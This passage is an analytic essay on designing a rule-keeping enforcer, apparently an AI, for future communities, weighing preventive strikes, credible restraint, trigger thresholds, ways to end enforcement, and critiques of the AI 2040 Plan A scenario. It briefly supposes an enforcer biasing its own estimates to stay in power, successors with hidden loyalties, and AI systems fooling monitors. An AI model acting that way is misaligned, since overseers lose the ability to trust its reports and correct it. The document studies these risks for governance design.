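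Osirak was a declared reactor, supplied by France and open to international inspectors, but the programme that replaced it was hidden. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, warns that strikes can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. If an enforcer bombs what one community has declared, other communities are likely to declare less.

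The brief also offers a plausible hypothesis that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country with a single research reactor may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has more reason to after being attacked. Striking early therefore looks most effective, but Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that early attacks are also the least legitimate under international law. The attacks that delayed proliferation came well before any nuclear threat was imminent.

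These studies predate the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had several important sites, and Kreps and Fuhrmann had warned that many of the conditions behind earlier successes were missing there. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years.

The prospect of retaliation or bad publicity doesn't seem to restrain attackers much. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and found that the perceived threat mattered more than the expected consequences of attacking. But Fuhrmann says India called off an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly for fear of international condemnation. He also finds that dictatorships are more likely targets than democracies,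 because their neighbours trust them less. An enforcer that judged communities the same way would be harshest on closed and authoritarian ones, which the framework is supposed to tolerate as long as people can leave.

A growing economy is a much worse target than a nuclear programme. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility that the attacker needed to destroy. An economy has no such facility, so an enforcer would have to wreck power stations and factories in large numbers to set back its growth. Destroying half of a community's capability would be an enormous act of violence, and it would gain the enforcer 23 years if the community grew at 3 per cent a year but less than three years at 30 per cent. The enforcer would then have to attack again, against a community that now hated it, while other communities considered combining before they were attacked too.

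### A community whose only offence is growth

Nozick considered almost exactly this situation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people watch a protection agency gain members, fear what it will do once it dominates, and wonder whether they may forbid others to join. He compared them to a country watching a neighbour. The country may attack if the neighbour is about to invade or has announced that it will invade when it is ready, but not merely because the neighbour is getting stronger and might well turn aggressive later. Nozick's distinction rests on whether the harm still depends on a further major decision to do wrong, not only on how probable the harm is. If it does depend on such a decision, nobody may prohibit the earlier act, unless that act is a planned prelude to the wrong.

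By this test, a community may build as many power stations as it likes until it decides to use them for conquest. But the test works best when the enforcer has time to act between the wrong decision and the harm, and an enforcer that is already outmatched has no such time. A community that has been peaceful for two centuries could quickly decide on conquest, and by then the enforcer couldn't stop it.

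Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a state to strike first if the other side clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 met these conditions. He rejected wars to preserve a balance of power, partly because power is always shifting and such wars would never end. A community that is only growing meets the last condition at most.

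The MIRI treaty draft avoids having to establish intent by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption is easier to defend when the limit is public and few people would cross it innocently. A breached cap might therefore justify action that economic growth alone would not, since growth has too many innocent explanations to support such a presumption.

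Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) focuses on the individuals a preventive attack would harm, rather than on states. In his view, people are liable to attack only if they are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Most people in a growing community have threatened nobody. Its leaders may have no plans to attack, and if they do, even its soldiers may not know about them. McMahan doesn't rule out preventive war entirely. People who have already helped prepare a wrong may be liable, and preventing a great enough harm can sometimes justify harming people who aren't. But the second justification requires good evidence that the harm is coming, and a community's growth isn't good evidence of what anyone in it intends.

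Dropping these scruples and counting only lives would permit too many attacks. If a strike would kill 10,000 people and the community has a 1 per cent chance of one day killing a billion, the expected saving is about ten million lives. But every growing community has some small chance of doing something terrible, so the enforcer would have to attack them one after another, and its designers would have built the conqueror that the framework was supposed to prevent. The argument also depends entirely on the 1 per cent estimate, and nobody knows how to make such an estimate for a society a century ahead.

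Milder measures are easier to justify, but they still disadvantage the restricted community. Nozick thought that a society which restrains dangerous people before they have done wrong must compensate them for the disadvantages. If an enforcer holds a community to 1 per cent growth when it would have grown at 3, after fifty years the community has little more than a third of the capability it could have had. The other communities get the safety, so they should presumably provide the compensation. They couldn't offer chips or energy, because those would restore the capability the restriction was meant to withhold. Medicines, works of art or a guarantee of protection might be suitable, if the restricted community wanted them.

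### An enforcer that doesn't mind declining

The states in Fearon's model want as much as they can get, and each assumes that the other does too. Designers can build an enforcer that cares only about whether the rules are kept, and not about its own position. In the worked example, an enforcer facing a q of 0.5 struck because the community was certain to exploit its new strength. For an enforcer that cares only about the rules, waiting is worth the full 10 if the community goes on keeping them voluntarily, and 4.6 if the community exploits its strength. Striking is worth 8, so this enforcer attacks only if it thinks exploitation is more than about 37 per cent likely.

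An enforcer told to maximise compliance over all future time has a reason to attack a growing community before the community overtakes it, because it can't enforce anything without power. The designers could instead tell it to stop breaches as they occur, without trying to secure future compliance. Such an enforcer would never attack a community for growing, and the community would eventually overtake it without a fight.

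A compromise is to publish in advance a fixed list of events that allow the enforcer to act early. A community would then know how far it could go safely and would have less reason to hide or hurry. It would still need some assurance that the enforcer would keep to the list.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between states. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first. One obstacle is what the paper calls the power shift problem: new power may be worth so much that no penalty is large enough to deter a state from breaking its promise. The other is the type shift problem, in which intentions may change because leaders are replaced or because power corrupts them.

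Both apply fully to a rising community trying to reassure the enforcer. An expensive gesture of goodwill proves little, because a community planning conquest gains even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, and would make the gesture just as readily. Patell and Guest think it is more promising for the community to put something valuable in escrow, such as AI chips housed in a jurisdiction that can seize or destroy them if the community breaks its promise. But the deposit has to grow with the community's output. If output grows by 30 per cent a year, a deposit initially worth a year's output is worth less than a tenth of a year's output after a decade.

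A capped enforcer has an easier task when it makes the promise itself. Its power isn't rising, and if its goals really are fixed, no election or palace coup will change them. Its designers can also remove its ability to break the promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One of their speculative examples is the active shield, a weapon that works only in response to aggression. An active shield has to determine whether an attack has taken place, and both its owner and its enemies have reasons to fool it. A weapon that switches off outside a permitted area is simpler because it only has to detect its own location. A detachment with such weapons could guard the space between communities without being able to bomb anyone's factories.

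Before relying on this, communities would have to verify that the enforcer they know about has the guarantee, and that there is no other enforcer or stock of ordinary weapons they don't know about. Patell and Guest consider the equivalent claims about American AI extremely difficult to verify, and verifying the second might require intrusive searches.

They also discuss automatic degradation, in which evidence of an unprovoked strike locks or destroys the attacker's own key assets. An enforcer's weapons might shut down if it attacked without a published trigger. But anyone who could forge the evidence could disarm the enforcer. A capped enforcer becomes easier to fool as the communities advance, so a safeguard that was sound at first might become a way to defeat it within a few centuries.

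Somebody will have to repair or replace the enforcer, and the replacement might not keep the promise. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each AI system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous if it works, because it means suppressing people's ability to change an AI system's goals and could make a badly chosen principle permanent. An enforcer's designers face the same choice, because any access that lets them correct a bad trigger also lets them delete a good one. Requiring long public notice of any change would give communities time to object, but also time to arm.

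Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard to achieve if rivals are sure that a country will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it, but more feasible if they are uncertain. Partial reassurance may then be enough to stop them from attacking. Similarly, a framework might work if the enforcer and the communities trust each other just enough to prefer waiting to fighting.

### Where to set the trigger

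A published trigger still needs a specific level. Suppose a community can break a framework rule once its capability reaches 100, and can double its capability every six months once it tries. If the enforcer takes nine months to confirm what is happening and act, the community's capability will grow 2.8-fold in that time, so the enforcer has to start when the true figure is no more than 35.

The enforcer can't see the true figure. If its estimates may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, it must act on any reading above 24, because the community might really be at 35. This trigger is safe for the framework, but the enforcer may attack a community that is really at 16, a sixth of the dangerous capability. If the designers instead promise that no community below 50 will ever set off the trigger, they have to place it at a reading of 75, and a community could reach 112 before the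 enforcer moves, which is too late.

The designers can reduce this dilemma by matching the response to the evidence. The enforcer could send inspectors at a reading of 24 and reserve force for later. If inspection cuts the possible error to a factor of 1.1, the trigger for force can rise to 32, and no community below 29 is at risk. If the enforcer can also act within three months instead of nine, the trigger can rise to 64, and every community below 58 is safe. Better measurement and a faster response would help both sides more than an earlier attack.

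Rapid growth undoes much of the gain. If the community could double its capability every month, the enforcer would have to act at a reading of 11, even with the better inspections and the three-month response. The enforcer could then mistakenly attack a community with only a tenth of the dangerous capability.

A community may also refuse to admit the inspectors, perhaps only to protect its defences. If refusal automatically triggers force, the enforcer will sometimes attack people who were only guarding themselves, but if it doesn't, every community with something to hide will refuse.

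## Accepting that enforcement will end

If designers refuse to cap the communities or attack them for growing, some community will probably outmatch the enforcer one day. The enforcer may still be worth building. Suppose, with invented figures, that communities with no enforcer face a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that ruins them all, and that an enforcer cuts this to 0.1 per cent for 200 years. Their chance of avoiding the war for those 200 years rises from 13 to 82 per cent. If the annual risk then returns to 1 per cent, the expected wait for the war is about 260 years from the start, compared with 100 years without an enforcer. If the communities have learned by then to hold the risk at 0.1 per cent on their own, the expected wait is 1,000 years. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the communities do before the enforcer is outmatched.

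A planned end also does less damage than a defeat. A community that overthrows the enforcer chooses when to attack, probably when its neighbours are unprepared, and may capture the enforcer's ships and its records of everyone's defences. An enforcer that leaves on purpose can give its ships to the weakest communities, delete the records and guard the handover against anyone who tries to exploit it. It has to begin early, though, because if it waits until it has only twice the capability it needs, giving away half its strength will leave it with nothing to spare.

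### What the time can buy

The most direct way to use the time before enforcement ends is to make the enforcer unnecessary. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a defender with enough force at every entry point can hold off an attacker of any size. If each community built such defences while the enforcer kept the peace, the ban on conquest would no longer need an enforcer. But the same defences would keep rescuers out, so the designers would have to secure the right to leave before the communities finished building. They might put an embassy with its own ships inside every community, as in Alexander's archipelago, and have neighbouring communities staff it after the enforcer was gone.

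Communities can also practise settling their own disputes. For the last fifty years of its term, the enforcer might leave disputes to a court run by the communities and step in only when the court failed. Good results would be encouraging but weak evidence, because everyone would know the enforcer was still there. Withdrawing from one star system for a decade would be a better test, although a patient would-be conqueror would behave well until the withdrawal was permanent.

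Moral questions also take time to settle. Forethought calls for careful reflection before anyone finalizes the code its nightwatchmen would enforce, because a bad code enforced with overwhelming force could prevent moral progress. For example, applying a rule against creating vast suffering requires knowing which kinds of digital mind can suffer, and nobody knows that yet.

### How existing designs end

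Some designers would spend the time mainly on building a better successor. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He assumes that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable, so his machine has a mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. He says he has no idea what happens afterwards, and that this is the point of having 200 years of protected research.

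The mandate sets a deadline, but the nanny can hand over only if a more intelligent AI exists. The nanny also has orders to prevent technologies that threaten its work, so it would have to let people build its replacement while stopping everyone else from building anything similar. If year 200 arrived and nobody trusted the only candidate, the mandate would still require the nanny to yield, though its inhibition against defying the wishes of a strong majority might hold it back.

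Forethought ties the end of enforcement to physical conditions rather than a fixed date. Its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable star system and, ideally, after the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. A disaster such as vacuum decay would then destroy only the galaxy where it started. On plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

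Nobody can fake this condition or bring it about early. But it is about 150 billion years away, so a capped enforcer could last that long only if it began near technological maturity. Even then, galaxies bound together by gravity could still harm one another. Forethought also concedes that once the enforcer switched off, nothing would prevent vast suffering inside a galaxy.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, is a much more detailed plan for temporary restraint. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

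Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the chips that already exist, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. By the plan's estimate, they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies keep training AI systems below a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.

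In the scenario, the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment in guarded data centres. Around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, but human leaders still make day-to-day policy.

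Alexander gives several reasons against keeping the ceiling low indefinitely. Arms control treaties tend to lapse, as the last of the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons did in 2026. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips could use them to gain a decisive strategic advantage in somewhat more than a decade, by the plan's estimate. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, which would make hidden projects harder and harder to find. And a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help them avoid, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

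*A short summary of AI 2040* compares its plan with what it calls Plan S, under which frontier AI stops becoming more capable. It says Plan S would be preferable if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little for safety. But it says even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. It also says the best versions of Plan S, too, are based on the expectation that the deal will end and include preparations for what comes next.

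A capped enforcer's lead over the community it polices shrinks, even though the enforcer doesn't lose interest as governments do. Its designers therefore also have to make use of its restraint on the community while that restraint is still strong.

### Objections to Plan A

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make its own failure more dangerous. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030, but global computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

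A framework has the same problem if its communities grow freely until the enforcer leaves. After 200 years of peace and 3 per cent annual growth, they would have about 400 times their original capability to use against each other.

Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres go in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If one country cheats, both lose their data centres. Davidson doubts that the wronged country would go through with it. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, and if America cheated, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, because China would lose its own. China would also have to wreck America's chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the economy, or America could quickly rebuild.

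Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would add an AI enforcer to a plan that relies on governments. If the enforcer were capped, it might have less than a few days to detect a violation while millions of expert-level AI systems looked for ways to fool it.

Davidson's alternative is to stop adding computers and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That would leave less unused capacity to exploit if the deal failed. The world could also switch to adding computers later, whereas nobody would want to demolish data centres after building them. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and the resulting systems may reason in ways people can't read. Davidson leans towards starting with software but is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

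The blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. One dispute in the scenario depends on a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". Governments would want firmer rules before they put their economies at a rival's mercy, and would worry that a rival might trigger the destruction to gain some unrelated advantage. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a dangerous AI project is under way. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better structure, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present.

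Séb Krier makes almost the reverse complaint, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite.

A researcher at METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, strongly defends the plan's openness on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If outsiders could see all AI research, they could discover dangers they hadn't known to ask about and see for themselves whether a company was following a rule. But the researcher thinks this would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

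Some people object to the handover itself. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* says giving control to AI in barely over a decade would be "indescribably abhorrent" and prefers Plan S. Another replies that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia. The timing is a weak point even for those who accept the goal, because alignment becomes a mature science only in 2038 in the scenario. That gives most people about two years to understand the handover and decide whether they agree to it.

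### Rules that cannot lapse

A gap between one enforcer and the next, such as ten years without enforcement, matters much more for some rules than for others.

| Rule | What could happen in the gap | What a later enforcer could repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a levy | Communities stop paying | Nearly everything, by collecting arrears |
| No conquest | One community seizes another | It can return territory but not lives |
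| Right to leave | A community holds people captive | It can free them but not give back the years |
| No seizing unclaimed star systems | Probes leave at close to the speed of light | Very little, if nothing can catch them |
| No suffering on a vast scale | A community creates billions of minds in torment | It can stop the suffering if it can still get in |
| No destroying a region of space | Everyone in the region dies | Nothing |

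Forethought similarly says that surveillance could be lax enough for a few people to avoid their taxes but would have to be extremely robust against vacuum decay.

The last row concerns what Forethought and others call the vulnerable universe hypothesis, the idea that a single civilisation could destroy all the others within its reach. Jordan Stone's warning about such disasters depends on there being many powerful, independent actors in space. The physics is so uncertain that Stone's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent.

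The number of communities matters as much as how careful each one is. Suppose each of a million communities has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing such a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of disaster. A one-month gap in enforcement would carry a risk of about 8 per cent. With a hundred communities instead of a million, the risk would be about 1 per cent per century.

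A framework with few communities might therefore survive the end of enforcement, but one that had spread across the galaxy almost certainly wouldn't. To keep the combined risk across a million communities to 1 per cent over a thousand years, each community's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 100 billion, which better habits alone are unlikely to achieve.

The designers could retire most of the rules and keep a permanent watch for the few breaches that nobody can repair. Stone discusses a monitoring system, built into every civilisation's infrastructure, that would alert others to a dangerous project and immediately delete its records of everything else. Such a system would need little force of its own, but it would have to recognise the project, and a capped monitor might not. Somebody else would also have to be willing and able to act on the alert.

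Stone also considers limiting the resources each actor may own to less than a disaster would require. This could work for dangers that need the energy of a star, provided actors didn't pool their resources. But it would cap the communities permanently, and the designers may have chosen a temporary enforcer to avoid a permanent cap.

### When everyone knows the last day

Announcing the end of enforcement in advance gives communities time to prepare, but it can also weaken cooperation long before then. Suppose two communities each decide every year whether to arm in secret. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 3. If both do, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each can deter the other from arming by threatening to arm in later years if the other does.

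Now suppose both know the arrangement ends after year 200. In year 200 neither can retaliate later, so both arm. In year 199 both know they will arm the next year whatever happens, so restraint gains them nothing, and they arm then too. The same reasoning applies to year 198 and every year before it. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Real people don't reason so far ahead. In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported an experiment in which students played 25 games of this kind, each ten rounds long. Most learned to cooperate until shortly before the end, but with more experience they started to cheat earlier. AI systems advising the communities might reach the logical conclusion much faster.

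An enforcer that physically stops breaches is less exposed to this problem than a treaty, because it doesn't rely on threats about the future. If it controls every launch site, it can stop an invasion fleet from leaving on the last day of enforcement just as it could on the first. But the enforcer may need communities to pay for it, admit inspectors and report suspicious neighbours, and they have less reason to do any of this as the end approaches. They also have more reason to stockpile whatever the rules allow.

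Cooperation can survive a known end if the communities have something to lose afterwards. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed this in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) for games whose final round has more than one equilibrium (an outcome that no player can improve on by changing course alone). When every player does better in some of these equilibria than in others, the players can agree to choose a good one if everyone has cooperated and a bad one if somebody has cheated.

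For example, suppose that after the enforcer leaves, the two communities choose once between open and closed borders. Each gets 4 if both are open and 1 if both are closed. If only one closes its borders, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both open and both closed are equilibria, so the communities can agree to open their borders if neither has armed and close them otherwise. Arming in year 200 would gain a community 2 that year but reduce its payoff afterwards from 4 to 1, so neither arms. A trade league or defensive alliance that excludes cheats could deter arming in the same way, provided the members set it up before the enforcer leaves and would in fact exclude cheats.

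An uncertain end can also preserve cooperation. With the same yearly payoffs and no good equilibrium at the end, restraint is worthwhile if each year has at least a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. A 5 per cent chance of ending each year easily meets that condition. Drawing a secret date between years 150 and 200 doesn't, at least for perfectly calculating players, because they know year 200 is the last possible year and can reason backward from it. A capped enforcer has a similar problem even if nobody sets a date, because communities can estimate the crossing time. Their uncertainty about it may help, but it shrinks as the crossing gets closer.

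### A date, a condition or a successor

Founders who set a fixed date for enforcement to end must choose it when they know least about how fast the communities will grow. Suppose they expect 3 per cent growth and give an enforcer with a thousandfold lead a term of 200 years. If they are right, it still has 2.5 times the capability it needs when it leaves. If growth is 4 per cent, a community outmatches it after 173 years. If growth is 1 per cent, it leaves with 135 times the capability it needs, and the communities lose centuries of protection.

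Nobody can manipulate the end date, but communities can plan around it. One could build a merchant fleet that it could arm in a week, then wait for enforcement to end. The date also affects decisions long before it arrives. Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong's land ran until 1997, and the colony's governor raised its expiry in Beijing in 1979, partly because the government couldn't grant land leases beyond 1997.

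If the handover starts when a measured condition is met, its timing can depend on events. For example, the enforcer might start when its lead falls to ten times the required margin. If the community's capability grows by 3 per cent a year, that leaves 77 years to complete the handover, but at 30 per cent it leaves less than eight. It would be better to base the condition on the time remaining, for example by starting when the lead is estimated to be fifty years from falling to the required margin.

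Whoever makes the estimate then controls when enforcement ends. A community can exaggerate its strength to remove the enforcer early, perhaps by passing off empty hulls as warships, or hide its strength to catch the enforcer unprepared. An enforcer with an interest in staying could bias its own estimates. To limit this manipulation, the designers could take the median of estimates from all the communities. With 101 estimates, even fifty dishonest ones couldn't push the median outside the range of the honest ones. But honest estimates can also be wrong, and all of them would miss a secret weapon.

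Under renewal, the communities choose a successor with a higher ceiling at the end of each term, and the old enforcer keeps order while they test it. At 3 per cent growth, a successor that restored the original lead after 200 years would have to be about 400 times as capable as the enforcer it replaced, which is a large jump for anyone to check. Doubling the ceiling every 23 years would make each step easier to examine, but would require about nine steps over the same period. The smaller steps are safer overall only if each carries less than about a ninth of the risk of the large one.

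Renewal also gives communities a regular opportunity to demand changes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons used that decision to obtain new commitments on disarmament, but by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely, they gave up the same opportunity in future.

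The voting rule determines who can game a renewal. If each community has one vote, a large community can split into many to gain votes. If votes are proportional to population, the most populous communities choose the enforcer that will police them. Weighting votes by capability would give the most influence to the communities with the most to gain from a weak successor, which is close to what 1a3orn criticised in Plan A. A candidate successor could also have hidden loyalties to whoever built it, so communities would need full access to its design.

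The designers also have to decide what happens if the vote fails. If the old enforcer stays on, it eventually becomes too weak to do its job, and if it leaves, nothing replaces it. Either result would suit a community planning conquest, so it would try to block agreement. To prevent this, the founders could require the communities to approve a default successor early in each term, while the enforcer is still far ahead and no community can expect to gain soon from a deadlock.
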